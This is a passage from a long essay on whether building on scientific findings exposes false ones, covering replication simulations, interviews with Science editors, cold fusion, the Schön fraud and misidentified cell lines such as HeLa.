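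This happens partly because researchers cannot read everything and use a paper's status to decide what is worth reading. *Do "bad" citations have "good" effects?* (2023) describes this habit as self-reinforcing. Johan Chu and James Evans argued in *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (2021) that the problem worsens as fields grow. When a field publishes very many papers a year, its researchers rely on the well-known ones, and new papers rarely get enough attention to become well known. If they are right, most papers added to a large field, including the many that AI systems may soon produce, will report findings that nobody tests by using them.

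The evidence on whether citations are becoming more concentrated is mixed. Kozlowski and colleagues found that citations have become more evenly spread since 1980, by 5 to 8 percent on a standard measure of inequality. When they looked at reference lists and left out papers without citations, the trend reversed. Even if citations are more evenly spread, influence can still be narrow if researchers cite obscure papers only in passing.

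### The case for leaving unused findings alone

Defenders of the argument from use can accept all of this. If nobody relies on a false finding, it misleads nobody, and checking it would take money and time from something more useful. Checking a finding in advance is worthwhile when *q* × *p* × *L* > *c*, where *q* is the chance that anyone will use the finding, *p* the chance that it is false, *L* the extra loss if this emerges only through use, and *c* the cost of checking. Suppose a replication costs $10,000, a false finding would cost its users $100,000, and 40 percent of findings are false. Checking a finding that people are certain to use prevents an expected loss of $40,000, but if the chance of use is one in twenty, that falls to $2,000.

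It therefore makes sense to wait until somebody wants to use a finding. Their interest is then a reason to check it and, as at BASF, they may also pay for the check. Davis-Stober, Sarafoglou and colleagues, in *How can we make sound replication decisions?* (2025), describe a similar attitude in computer science, where "natural selection" is supposed to decide which results are worth making fully reproducible. The idea is that if a method is effective, other laboratories will release improved versions of the code. Requiring everyone to make their results fully reproducible before publication would slow down researchers with few resources.

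Lewandowsky and Oberauer (2020), in *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science*, tested this reasoning in a simulation. Their scientists explore a grid of 100 possible effects, each combining something an experimenter can vary with something the experimenter can measure. About 9 percent of the effects are real. In each round the scientists run 100 experiments on effects picked at random. An experiment has either an 80 or a 50 percent chance of detecting a real effect, and a 5 percent chance of a false positive when there is none. Lewandowsky and Oberauer compared two regimes over 1,000 rounds:

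- Private replication: scientists repeat every significant result before publication and publish only those that succeed again. The community then decides which of the published findings are interesting.
- Public replication: scientists publish every significant result straight away, and the community repeats only the interesting ones.

The simulation gives each finding a citation count *n*, drawn at random from a curve fitted to 1,665 psychology articles from 2014. Nearly 40 percent of psychology articles had five citations or fewer within three years. The chance that the community finds a result interesting is 1/(1 + e^(−(*n* − *q*)/*t*)), where *q* is now the 90th percentile of the curve, about 23 citations, and a larger *t* makes the threshold more gradual. A finding with 20 citations has about a 5 percent chance of attracting interest when *t* is 1 and a 43 percent chance when *t* is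 10.

The two regimes discovered about the same number of real and interesting effects, but private replication took around ten more experiments per round, or about 10 percent of the total effort. This was true at both levels of power, although the scientists found fewer effects when power was low. The expected numbers are easy to work out for 80 percent power. The first 100 experiments give 0.8 × 9 + 0.05 × 91 = 11.75 significant results, of which 7.2 are real. If exactly a tenth of findings are interesting, the rest follows:

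| Per 100 initial experiments | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Replications | 11.75 | 1.2 |
| Real, interesting effects confirmed | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Published findings without a replication | 0 | 10.6 |
| False findings among these | 0 | 4.1 |

In the model, how interesting a finding is doesn't depend on whether it is true. The community therefore ends up with the same confirmed effects whether it discards the boring findings before or after replication, but discarding them first saves the expense of replicating them.

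Replicating only some results saves more effort when a good theory guides the research. In this version, all the real effects lie within a block of 16 squares, and scientists with a perfect theory experiment only there. More than half of their experiments test real effects, and 100 experiments give about 47 significant results. Repeating all of those results brings the total to about 147 experiments, compared with about 105 if the community repeats only a tenth of them. In the simulation, full replication took nearly 40 percent more effort, and 50 percent or more when scientists also treated convincing evidence of no effect as a result to replicate.

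Lewandowsky's essay *Solving the replication crisis by replicating less* says the conclusion follows inevitably from one assumption, that scientists find some results more interesting than others. If they found all results equally interesting, they would replicate everything under either regime, and neither would save any effort.

The public regime still depends on dedicated replication. Scientists in the model repeat interesting findings to learn whether they are true, and never discover an error by trying to use a finding. The simulation therefore supports selective checking, but not the view that checking is unnecessary.

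### False findings left in the journals

The comparison also leaves out any harm from the false findings that stay in print, since it counts only experiments and discoveries. In the table above, 39 percent of the published findings without a replication are false. Lewandowsky and Oberauer also simulated p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one is significant, by raising the rate of false positives to 20 percent. The public regime still needed fewer experiments. But 100 experiments would then produce 18.2 false positives and 7.2 real effects, so 72 percent of the unreplicated findings in the journals would be false.

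Replication Index's *Robust Science with Low Replicability?* objects that the simulation never tested the claim in the paper's title. The model addresses how many original studies to repeat, which is a separate question from how reliable those studies should be. The critique also objects that the simulated scientists are honest and run studies with adequate power, which makes replication less necessary, while social psychologists often do neither. This second objection is somewhat unfair, because some of the simulations include p-hacking or 50 percent power. Those simulations show that selective replication is still more efficient in a badly run field, but the critique is right that they don't show such a field is robust.

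Leftover errors are harmless only if people leave them alone, and reviewers often don't. A systematic review is supposed to include every study that meets its criteria, however obscure. Suppose ten equally large studies have tested a useless treatment. Seven of them average no effect, and three that nobody has cited found an effect of 0.4 by chance. The pooled estimate is 0.12, so a doctor who relies on the review is unknowingly relying on the three chance results. Publication bias makes this worse, as it did in Romero's simulations.

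Findings can also attract interest late. According to *Reviving the past* (2015), 28 percent of citations in 1990 were to articles at least ten years old, and this share grew in seven of nine broad research areas over the next two decades. In Golosovsky's data, the share of uncited papers was still falling after 25 years. Nicolaisen and Frandsen also mention a study of demography in which uncited articles became no less likely to be cited as they aged. So nobody can be sure that a neglected finding will stay unused. A defender can reply that whoever revives an old finding can check it then. That is reasonable if they do check, but the original data and materials may be gone by then.

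Researchers neglect true findings along with false ones. Lewandowsky and Oberauer report that citations do not predict whether a result will replicate, and the experts they surveyed at a psychology conference did not expect them to. Readers still seem to treat a low citation count as a bad sign. Teplitskiy and colleagues showed some respondents a paper's citation count and hid it from the rest. Seeing the count lowered respondents' opinion of papers in the bottom half for citations. In the simulation, about 6.5 real effects per 100 experiments are published under the public regime, but nobody tries to replicate them.

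### Whether demand brings about checks

The defence also assumes that researchers check the findings they do want. Gilad Feldman, a psychologist whose team has completed over 120 replications, disputes this. *The value of replications goes beyond replicability* (Feldman, 2025) cites estimates that direct replications are about 0.2 percent of publications in psychology and 0.54 percent in education. His team has worked on findings from as far back as the 1970s that had thousands of citations but no published independent direct replication. Researchers may have tried to repeat some of these findings privately, but the published record shows little sign of it.

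In the public regime, the community replicates roughly a tenth of published findings. By Feldman's figure, psychologists would have to publish about fifty times as many replications to match that. Lewandowsky and Oberauer's result therefore supports replicating much more than psychologists do now, though it also counts against replicating everything.

The contrast with BASF suggests that demand for a finding leads people to check it when they stand to lose something if it is false. BASF had no use for a process that didn't work, but a psychologist who needs a reference for a paper's introduction can cite a false finding as easily as a true one unless a reader objects. Even people with something to lose may check too late, as Haber did with the gold.

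### Choosing what to replicate

Lewandowsky and Oberauer accept that their public regime would be risky under current publishing habits, because journalists and other researchers may take an unreplicated result as established. They are especially worried about clinical trials. They propose that journals publish new findings provisionally, with an embargo of about a year on media coverage and citation, and invite others to replicate them. If a replication succeeds, the replicators become co-authors of a permanent version. If it fails, the journal withdraws the paper and publicly credits the replicators. A finding that nobody tries to replicate becomes permanent with a note saying so. Later readers would then know which findings had been ignored, but an embargo on citation would also delay the interest that is supposed to guide the choice of what to replicate.

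Davis-Stober and colleagues, including Oberauer, point to a milder version at the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. The journal gives a badge to articles whose results others have reproduced, and publishes reports of successful and failed attempts alongside the originals.

Another approach is to rank findings by the value of replicating them. Peder Isager and colleagues have proposed estimating this value from the original paper's citations and sample size. Citations approximate how much the finding matters, and a small sample means more uncertainty about whether it is true. Importance and uncertainty roughly correspond to *q* × *L* and *p* in the condition for checking. Anyone can look up both numbers for thousands of papers. But citations are a poor guide to who would suffer from an error, and a large sample does not protect against a biased method.

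Feldman objects that citation counts also reflect old inequalities of power in academia, so a ranking based on them would direct replicators away from good work that gatekeepers had pushed aside. He also complains that reviewers have used the criterion to judge replications his team had already finished, although it is meant to help people decide which ones to start. Replicators also often find mistakes in the original methods or analysis that are unrelated to whether the effect recurs. Feldman acknowledges that his investment in replication probably influences his views.

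Davis-Stober and colleagues doubt that a single rule can suit every purpose. Researchers testing a theory that makes several predictions often learn more from testing a second prediction than from repeating the first experiment. For someone trying to explain a phenomenon, knowing that it is real and how widely it holds matters more. A vaccine that billions of people may receive justifies large and expensive replications before widespread use, because otherwise patients would be the ones to discover the error.

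## When building on a finding tests it

People can use a finding and still not learn whether it is true. The argument from use requires that work built on a false finding fails (premise 2) and that the people doing the work trace the failure to the finding (premise 3). But experiments also fail for many other reasons, and in some fields this happens so often that a failure is only weak evidence against the finding.

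### Replicating in order to use

For *Self-correction in science* (2021), the sociologists David Peterson and Aaron Panofsky contacted all 189 members of the Board of Reviewing Editors at *Science*, the experts who give submitted papers a first reading. They interviewed 60 of them: 36 life scientists, 16 physical scientists and 8 social scientists. They asked how often these researchers repeated other people's published work, how often they succeeded, and what they did when they failed.

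Hardly any of the scientists repeated a study just to find out whether it was true. An immunologist and a neurobiologist said they could not spare the effort or the people. A plant biologist assumed published results were true and repeated an experiment only when it became relevant to his own research. But scientists commonly reproduced part of a finding in order to use it, which Peterson and Panofsky call integrative replication. They are free to change the procedure. If one reagent is unavailable, they try another, and if the result appears, the attempt has succeeded. In diagnostic replication, researchers reproduce a finding to judge whether it is true, so they have to match the original procedure and accept whatever result they get.

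The two motives can coincide. BASF wanted ammonia, which is an integrative motive, but when the process failed, Bosch ran a diagnostic experiment by heating the iron in hydrogen alone. Peterson and Panofsky propose six theses about when integrative replication also serves as diagnosis:

1. Researchers rarely replicate purely to test a claim, but they often replicate in order to use it.
2. Attempts to use a finding provide varying amounts of evidence about whether it is true.
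3. They provide stronger evidence when task uncertainty is lower.
4. They provide weaker evidence when task uncertainty is higher.
5. When a faithful replication takes special effort, researchers may ask whether a finding is worth more of their time instead of whether it is true.
6. When a faithful replication is difficult and its result ambiguous, they may prefer organic correction to formal correction.

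Task uncertainty, an idea from the sociologist Richard Whitley, is how far an experiment depends on unknown variables, unstandardized methods or personal skill.

### Physicists and immunologists

In fields with low task uncertainty, the editors took a failed replication to mean that the original work was flawed. A condensed matter physicist said that if one group does something, another should be able to do it within six months, because everyone has the same technologies and standard techniques, and that if nobody can, the first group was either incompetent or dishonest. A biochemist told the interviewers that he had never failed to reproduce a finding in his field.

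Structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins, described similar confidence. A proposed structure has to agree with the protein's sequence and with what chemists know about how atoms bond, so researchers have several ways to notice a mistake. One of them thought that repeating a published structure would be pointless if the original statistics were good, because he didn't expect to find anything different. Some macroeconomists check each other's results by downloading the same data and rerunning the calculation. Nobody publishes these checks when they succeed, so a field that replicates routinely can look as if it never does.

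Immunologists and cell biologists were much slower to draw conclusions from a failed replication. One immunologist was often unwilling to hold a failure against the original study, because the postdoc who attempted the replication might not be good enough. A neuropathologist called it naive to assume that a failure undermines the original claim, since complex experiments can give different results in different laboratories for reasons nobody has identified. A cell biologist described an experiment that took him about a year to master. He had to film one living cell for an hour, take the slide off the microscope, stain it, and find the same cell again among thousands. A newcomer's failure at this experiment would mostly be evidence about their own technique.

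The boundary does not follow the usual division between hard and soft sciences. Materials science lies between physics and chemistry, but one materials scientist complained that researchers claim extraordinary properties for a new material and then say they had a "magic batch" and cannot make another without impurities. Structural biology, a life science, has few such problems. Fields can deliberately lower task uncertainty by agreeing on standard materials and methods, though this may discourage exploratory research.

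The interviews have limits, most of which Peterson and Panofsky acknowledge. The editors were older and worked at richer institutions than the average scientist, and they may have described their habits inaccurately. But they also volunteered unflattering facts, which people defending the status quo had reason to leave out. A bigger problem is that the same people judged how uncertain their experiments were and explained what their failures meant. The study therefore shows how researchers interpret failures, but not whether they are right. For example, when an immunologist blames a postdoc for a failed experiment, the finding it relied on may be false.

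### What one failure shows

Invented numbers can illustrate the difference between these fields. Suppose that in a field with low task uncertainty, an attempt to use a finding fails 95 percent of the time if the finding is false and 5 percent of the time if it is true. In a field with high task uncertainty, the figures are 90 and 50 percent. For each field, dividing the first figure by the second gives the factor by which a single failure should multiply the odds that the finding is false.

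| | Low task uncertainty | High task uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Use fails if the finding is false | 95% | 90% |
| Use fails if the finding is true | 5% | 50% |
| After one failure, starting from even odds | 19 to 1 against | 1.8 to 1 against |
| After one failure, starting from 4 to 1 in favour | 4.75 to 1 against | 2.2 to 1 in favour |

Building on a false finding fails almost as reliably in the second field as in the first, so premise 2 is nearly as secure there. Premise 3 is weaker there, because building on a true finding also fails half the time. The last row matters because users usually start out trusting the finding. A researcher who thinks four out of five published findings are true should still believe this one after a failure in the second field, so the immunologist's reluctance to blame the original study may be rational.

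An endocrinologist in the study roughly estimated that half the findings his laboratory tries to build on do not work robustly enough to be worth pursuing. He guessed that 10 or 20 percent of all the findings it tries would still fail if the laboratory put all its effort into them. If those are the false findings, and they all fail at the first attempt, then 38 to 44 percent of the true findings also fail at the first attempt. One failure therefore raises the odds that a finding is false by a factor of only two or three.

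By the same figures, 60 to 80 percent of the findings his laboratory drops are ones it could have reproduced with more work. He drops them because other projects look more worthwhile, the attitude described in the fifth thesis, and does not claim that they are false. Organic correction can then remove most false findings from use, but it also removes an even larger number of true ones, and nobody can tell them apart.

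Several failures are more informative than one if they are independent. Five such failures that each shift the odds by a factor of 1.8 together shift them by 1.8⁵, or about 19, as much as a single failure in the field with low task uncertainty. Five failures in the same laboratory may share a cause, though, such as a mislabelled chemical. Failures in five different laboratories would be better evidence, but only for someone who hears about all of them.

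### Trying until it works

When a finding doesn't work the first time, the endocrinologist's laboratory usually tries it again, and may try six or seven times if the finding would be especially useful. Retrying makes the laboratory less likely to reject a true finding because of bad luck, but more likely to accept a false one. If a false finding appears to work in 10 percent of tries, through chance or contamination, the probability that it will appear to work at least once in six tries is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47 percent.

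A true finding that works half the time would also pass, with a probability of 98 percent. Knowing only that a finding worked at least once in six tries therefore shifts the odds in its favour by a factor of 0.98/0.47, or about 2.1. A success at the first attempt would have shifted them by a factor of 0.5/0.1, or 5. If the laboratory succeeds only on the sixth try and counts the five failures as evidence, the odds shift against the finding by a factor of about 3.8.

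That calculation is unfair if the early tries were practice. The cell biologist who spent a year learning to find the same cell twice would have failed at first whether or not his hypothesis was true, so those failures are not evidence about it. Practice and luck are easy to tell apart in principle, because a laboratory that has mastered a real effect can keep producing it, while a lucky result will probably not recur. The argument from use is therefore stronger when a laboratory needs the result every day, for example because it has adopted a method. If the laboratory needs only one positive result before moving on to the next question, an error goes uncorrected.

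### Many assumptions at once

In 1906 the physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that nobody can test a hypothesis on its own. A prediction follows from a hypothesis only when it is combined with assumptions about the instruments, the materials and much else. If the prediction fails, it follows only that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong. Earp and Trafimow (2015), in *Replication, falsification, and the crisis of confidence in social psychology*, stress that this applies to replication attempts as well as to tests of a theory.

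Duhem's problem also explains how a field can reach a failure rate of 50 percent without anyone being careless. Suppose an experiment depends on a true finding and on fourteen other assumptions, each with a 95 percent chance of being correct. The chance that all fourteen are correct is 0.95¹⁴, or about 49 percent, so the experiment fails about half the time. A researcher looking for the cause would have good reason to check the untried reagent or the new student's work before doubting the finding.

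Capable scientists have indeed failed to reproduce true findings. In *The Replication Myth*, an opinion piece in Scientific American, the neuroscientist Jared Horvath recalls that Marin Mersenne repeated Galileo's experiment of rolling a ball down a board, could not match his precision, and suspected him of making it up. Three centuries later, Felix Ehrenhaft repeated Robert Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge and got results so variable that he took them as evidence for fractions of that charge. Galileo and Millikan were right about the physics. Horvath concludes that irreproducible results can be useful and that science advances on them anyway. That may be so, but it weakens the argument from use, because successfully using a finding then doesn't prove that it is true.

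When researchers disagree about whether an experiment was done properly, they normally judge by whether it gave the right result. But if they are arguing about whether the effect exists, they need a good experiment to learn what the right result is, and they can't yet tell which experiments are good. The sociologist Harry Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress. One of his cases was Joseph Weber's claim around 1970 to have detected gravitational waves with large metal bars. Other physicists built detectors and saw nothing, and each side could blame the other's detectors. Ostwald did the same when he blamed BASF's inexperienced chemist.

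Collins also studied laboratories that were trying to build a new type of gas laser, the TEA laser. They could not do it from published instructions alone and needed contact with someone who had already built one. But there was no regress, because everyone could see whether a laser worked. Researchers whose laser produced no beam knew that they had failed, and they knew that the design was sound because others had working lasers. The regress is therefore most serious when the only sign of a competent experiment is the disputed effect.

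Peterson and Panofsky found that some editors used the regress to avoid arguments. These editors appealed to hidden differences between laboratories, as Collins's scientists had done to win arguments. A biomedical engineer would not believe any report of irreproducibility unless both laboratories had worked together to find the cause. This is a reasonable standard for judging a colleague, but meeting it takes so much time and money that hardly any reported failure will. A geneticist estimated that repeating the work in one of his own papers would take five months and $250,000.

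### When the procedure changes

Researchers who build on a finding usually change the procedure, so many of their experiments amount to conceptual replications. Defenders of the status quo in psychology have argued that such replications make direct replication unnecessary. Pashler and Harris (2012), in *Is the Replicability Crisis Overblown?*, object that conceptual replication combined with publication bias can produce a literature that seems to confirm a nonexistent effect.

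If a new procedure that builds on a finding works, people count this as support for the finding and as evidence that it generalizes, but if it fails, they conclude that the procedure was unsuitable. Suppose 40 laboratories each try a different way of producing an effect that does not exist, and each has a 5 percent chance of a false positive. On average, two will succeed and publish, while 38 will blame their own design. A reader will find the original study and two apparent extensions, but not the 38 failures.

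In *On the scientific superiority of conceptual replications for scientific progress*, Crandall and Sherman (2016) defend conceptual replication by arguing that direct replication cannot solve Duhem's problem, because it repeats the original assumptions along with the original hypothesis. In the 1670s Ole Rømer noticed that the eclipses of one of Jupiter's moons came earlier when the Earth was closer to Jupiter, and inferred that light takes time to travel. He repeated the observations for years without convincing Giovanni Cassini, the director of the Paris Observatory, who had other explanations for the timing. In 1729 James Bradley derived a similar speed from a slight apparent movement of the stars. Cassini's objections to the eclipse evidence did not apply to Bradley's, and astronomers came to accept that the speed of light was finite.

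Two cases from social psychology show that repeating a procedure too faithfully can preserve its flaws. In 1956 Jack Brehm reported that after people choose between two things they like about equally, they rate the chosen one higher and the rejected one lower. Many laboratories repeated the experiment and got the same result, one of them with monkeys. In 2010 Chen and Risen identified a flaw that all the repetitions shared. People's first ratings are imprecise, and their choice reveals which item they preferred, so the second ratings can move apart even if choosing changes nothing. In the other case, James Stoner found in 1961 that people favoured riskier decisions after discussing them in a group. Dozens of psychologists spent a decade studying this "risky shift" with Stoner's materials, which happened to favour risk. When Moscovici and Zavalloni used different materials in 1969, they found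 that discussion makes groups more extreme in whichever direction they already lean.

Crandall and Sherman also describe a study by Crandall and others of whether thinking less makes people more politically conservative. The team tested people who had been drinking, people distracted by a second task, people under time pressure, and people told not to think too hard. All four groups moved in the predicted direction. Any one of these results could have been due to a peculiarity of alcohol or time pressure, but it would be a strange coincidence if all four were. This argument is strong if a team ran only four experiments but much weaker if it ran twelve and reported the four that worked, and readers may not be able to tell which it did.

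In reply to the charge of asymmetry, Crandall and Sherman say that people can also explain away failed direct replications, by pointing to differences in time, place or participants. This still happens. Replication Index, responding to a 2025 paper that recommends methods for valid replications, complains of an "explanatory asymmetry" in how psychologists account for failures. But Crandall and Sherman admit that a conceptual replication offers far more differences to blame. They recommend that researchers pilot their new procedures, check that a manipulation had its intended effect (for example, that distracted participants really were distracted), and publish failures. They also accept that direct replication is essential when a specific procedure will be used in policy or psychotherapy.

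These remedies would make conceptual replication a much better test, but they require researchers to design the experiment so that a failure will be informative. Someone who only wants to build on a finding has little reason to do that. The defence does show that changing the procedure helps researchers learn what a finding means once there is reason to believe it, but changing the procedure is a poor way to discover that an effect does not exist.

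### Cold fusion

Physicists rejected cold fusion within months, although failures to reproduce it were hard to interpret. Fleischmann and Pons had passed a current through heavy water, which contains deuterium in place of ordinary hydrogen, so that deuterium collected inside a palladium electrode. In some runs the cell suddenly warmed from about 30 to 50 °C with no increase in power, and stayed warm for two days or more. They released few details when they announced the result on 23 March 1989. The heat appeared only occasionally, after weeks, so anyone who saw none could have blamed the palladium or thought they hadn't waited long enough.

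But fusion has other consequences that physicists knew how to measure. Greco (2021), in *Review of 1989 and 2004 DOE Reports*, lists the energies released when two deuterium nuclei fuse. The two common reactions are about equally likely. One produces a neutron and releases 3.27 million electronvolts, and the other produces tritium and releases 4.03 million. Producing one watt of heat this way would take about 1.7 trillion reactions per second, and about half of them would emit a neutron. That many neutrons would have endangered anyone near the cell, so supporters had to propose an unknown kind of fusion that made helium and heat without the neutrons.

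Two early confirmations increased the excitement. On 10 April a group at Texas A&M University reported excess heat, and the Georgia Institute of Technology announced that it had detected neutrons. Georgia Tech withdrew its claim three days later, after finding that its detector gave false readings when it got warm. According to a June summary for the US government's Energy Research Advisory Board (1989), Sandia National Laboratories ran cells of the Utah type for up to 45 days and found no heat, tritium or neutrons. Sandia also had false alarms, including apparent bursts of neutrons. Its researchers tried other methods to get more deuterium into the metal. They reached 1.6 deuterium atoms per palladium atom and still saw no charged particles. A search for helium that included both Sandia and Texas A&M found none.

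The Los Angeles Times reported in *Advisers Urge Halting Federal ‘Cold Fusion’ Research* that by July a government panel had drafted its conclusion that the evidence for a new nuclear process was "not persuasive". A minority never accepted this. In 2004 the energy department had eighteen scientists review later research, and they split about evenly on whether the evidence for excess power was compelling, according to Scientific American. Berlinguette and colleagues (2019) tried again at several institutions, in case the original judgement had been premature. *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* reports that they found no evidence of the effect but learned more about metals that hold large amounts of hydrogen. In *Has the case for fusion gone cold?*, Ball thinks the team's later work vindicated its argument that hydrogen in palladium was worth studying even if cold fusion was not real.

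With cold fusion, researchers therefore escaped the experimenter's regress because the claim had consequences that did not depend on skill with a particular kind of electrolytic cell. Few findings in immunology or psychology have consequences so large and so easy to measure.

### The Schön fraud

Jan Hendrik Schön, a physicist at Bell Labs, seemed to have given organic materials remarkable properties, such as superconductivity in plastics. By 2001 he was publishing a paper every eight days. One editor whom Peterson and Panofsky interviewed was annoyed that people cite Schön as an embarrassment to physics. He thought Schön could never have got away with his fraud, because "you cannot survive when the whole world is trying to reproduce you".

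Many physicists tried to get Schön's results, but their failures did not immediately count against him. Garisto (2022), in *September 2002*, quotes Doug Natelson, one of several physicists who tried and failed to get superconductivity in the plastic polythiophene. After a few months, Natelson began to wonder whether the problem was his own inexperience. Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct* (2002) reports that physicists across the field did not know whether the technique was exceptionally hard to master or something else was wrong. Schön's method depended on an insulating layer of aluminium oxide that he applied with a particular machine in Konstanz, Germany. Other laboratories could not make layers that withstood such strong electric fields, so they had an obvious explanation for their failures.

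In the spring of 2002, physicists noticed that graphs in different papers by Schön looked suspiciously alike. A committee appointed by Bell Labs examined 24 allegations involving 25 papers and found misconduct in 16 of the 24. In a graph of superconductivity in polythiophene, two curves supposedly from different measurements matched at all but one point after the committee divided one of them by 3.96. For another set of results, Schön would have needed about 5,000 measurements to reach the precision he reported.

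Beasley, Datta and colleagues (2002) state in *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct* that Schön had deleted nearly all his raw data, that no working devices remained, and that key equipment no longer gave the same results. The committee therefore could not confirm or refute his claims directly. Two years of failed attempts by other laboratories had not refuted them either, and some physicists still hoped that some of his results would turn out to be real.

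The editor's confidence is still partly justified. So many groups were studying Schön's papers to copy his technique that someone was likely to notice the duplicated graphs. An obscure fraud would have had far fewer careful readers. Attempts to use his technique therefore helped to expose him, but not in the way premises 2 and 3 describe, because researchers who could not get it to work could not tell whether the fault was his or theirs.

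### How frauds usually come to light

In the same year as the Schön report, the physicist David Goodstein (2002), who had overseen misconduct cases at the California Institute of Technology, wrote that science is self-correcting in the sense that falsehoods will eventually be discovered. He thought serious misconduct was rare and almost always occurred in biomedical research. In the cases he had studied, the culprits were under career pressure, believed they already knew the answer, and worked in fields where nobody expects individual experiments to be precisely reproducible. This last condition, high task uncertainty, gives a dishonest researcher some protection because colleagues who cannot repeat the work blame themselves.

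After the psychologist Diederik Stapel admitted to inventing data, Stroebe, Postmes and Spears (2012), in *Scientific Misconduct and the Myth of Self-Correction in Science*, collected cases of fraud from several disciplines to see whether peer review or replication had exposed them. In most cases neither had, and the fraud was discovered because someone with inside information reported it. They found no evidence that psychology was more vulnerable than biomedicine. Their sample included only detected frauds that were easy to find, which limits what it can show about how common fraud is. But if later use often exposed frauds, more of the detected cases should have been discovered that way.

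A medical researcher in Peterson and Panofsky's study worked on the genetics of cancer as a young scientist. A famous competitor who seemed to have "golden hands" kept beating him to results. He thought he was incompetent, but the competitor was falsifying data.

Fraud is a hard case for the argument from use, because a clever fraudster reports what colleagues expect and may even be right. Schön insisted that he had seen the effects and had only made the graphs look better. Goodstein believed that most fraudsters think their claims are true. If an invented result is true, later work that uses it will succeed, and nothing will draw attention to the missing experiment. Honest errors are easier to expose in one respect, because the researchers who make them normally keep the data and will help look for the cause.

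### When use is a severe test

Building on a finding tests it severely when the new work would very probably fail if the finding were false and would seldom fail otherwise. The first condition depends on how much of the work relies on the finding. A laboratory that adopts a method for daily use will soon notice if it does not work, but one that uses a result only to motivate an experiment may never notice that the result is false. A laboratory may also never notice an error if it has inherited the original authors' mistake.

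The second condition is harder to meet where task uncertainty is high, but researchers can make it easier by adding a positive control, a parallel experiment known to work when everything else is in order. In the earlier example, true findings failed 50 percent of the time. Suppose that 45 of every 100 attempts have a fault that would also spoil the control, such as a bad reagent or poor technique. The laboratory discards those attempts. In the remaining 55, a true finding fails only 5 times, or 9 percent, while a false one still fails 90 percent of the time. One failure now shifts the odds against the finding by a factor of about 10 instead of 1.8.

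Retrying is also much less harmful if the laboratory decides in advance how many attempts to make and counts them all. In the same example, a true finding that passes the control will work about nine times in ten, so it doesn't need six attempts. Two failures in separate, properly controlled attempts would shift the odds against the finding by a factor of almost 100.

All this takes time that a researcher could have used for another project, and it makes integrative replication much more like diagnostic replication. BASF had good reason to pay for it, because no other available finding seemed likely to lead to cheap ammonia. The endocrinologist had less reason to do the extra work, because there were other findings to try.

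A researcher who does make the effort may not think it was worth it. A parasitologist told Peterson and Panofsky that he had doubted a paper that mattered to his own research, so his team repeated the work exactly. The finding failed to replicate, and the team took two years to publish that result. The journal neither retracted nor corrected the original paper. He said that next time he would probably just carry on with his own experiments.

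## Errors that later work shares: misidentified cell lines

Researchers whose work fails have a reason to look for an error, even if they end up blaming their own technique. But some errors don't make later work fail. Cancer biologists have worked for decades with cells that came from a different organ or person than the label indicates, and the experiments still gave clear, repeatable results. These cells are the hardest case for premise 2 of the argument from use, that work built on a false finding fails.

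### How one line replaces another

A cell line is a population of cells, grown from a tissue sample, that can keep dividing in the laboratory indefinitely. Researchers can freeze a line, thaw it years later and send samples to colleagues, so people on different continents can experiment on cells that are supposed to come from the same patient's tumour.

George Gey and colleagues at Johns Hopkins Hospital grew the first human cell line, HeLa, in 1951 from the cervical cancer of Henrietta Lacks, an African American woman. According to *Genetic Insights into the Economic Toll of Cell Line Misidentification* (2026), laboratories in those years passed cells to each other informally, without standard names or quarantine.

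HeLa cells divide quickly, and a few stray ones can take over another culture. Suppose HeLa cells double every day and the other cells double every two days. The ratio of HeLa to other cells then doubles every two days, so the descendants of one HeLa cell among a million others make up half the culture after 40 days and 99 percent after about 53. Researchers regularly discard part of each culture to make room for growth, so the original cells eventually disappear.

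The danger is greatest when a researcher is trying to establish a new line. Most tumour samples do not grow for long, so vigorous growth may be the contaminant. The researcher then names the line, describes it in a paper and sends it to colleagues, who pass it on under the false name. *Cell line authentication* (Souren, Fusenig and colleagues, 2022) cites a German cell bank's tests of 848 leukaemia and lymphoma lines received between 1990 and 2014. The contaminated share fell from 15 to 6 percent among lines from their originators or certified banks, but stayed between 14 and 18 percent among lines from other laboratories.

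### From enzymes to DNA profiles

In 1967 the geneticist Stanley Gartler published evidence that HeLa had taken over 18 other cell lines. The lines were supposed to come from different people and organs, but all had the same variant of the enzyme G6PD, a variant that occurs mainly in people of African descent. One of the lines was HEp-2, supposedly from a cancer of the larynx.

Walter Nelson-Rees confirmed and extended this in the 1970s by staining chromosomes to compare their banding patterns, looking for the same enzyme variant, and checking whether cells supposedly from male donors lacked a Y chromosome. He found HeLa in more than 40 cultures and published lists of them in *Science*, the last in 1981. Gartler and Nelson-Rees both met disbelief and resentment, and in 1981 *Nature* accused Nelson-Rees of vigilantism. A line's appearance on the list could mean that colleagues had spent years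 studying cells from the wrong organ, so they had reason to be upset.

In 2001, John Masters and colleagues proposed short tandem repeat (STR) profiling, a cheap and precise test, as the standard for identifying human cell lines. At certain places in human DNA, a short sequence repeats several times, and the number of repeats differs between people. Counting the repeats at about a dozen of these places can distinguish almost any two donors. Masters and colleagues hoped that journals would make the test a condition of publication.

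Amanda Capes-Davis and Ian Freshney published a register of misidentified lines in 2010, and a volunteer group, the International Cell Line Authentication Committee (ICLAC), has maintained it since 2012. ICLAC's *Register of Misidentified Cell Lines* (2026) contains 608 lines, and HeLa is the contaminant in 145 of them. For 560 of the lines, nobody knows of any surviving authentic cells. Weiskirchen (2026) points out in *ICLAC Has Released Version 14 of Its Misidentified Cell Line Register* that the register cannot be complete, because it contains only errors found by testing. The committee withdraws entries when new evidence clears a line.

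In 2010, the *International Journal of Cancer* began to require proof of identity for every human cell line. Its editors had tried to recruit other leading journals and funding agencies, which replied that authors and reviewers were responsible for avoiding the wrong cells. Many, including the US National Institutes of Health, have since adopted some kind of rule. But *The need for a worldwide consensus for cell line authentication* (2017), by Fusenig, Capes-Davis and colleagues, lists journal policies and shows that some publishers only encouraged testing.

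### A breast cancer line that was melanoma

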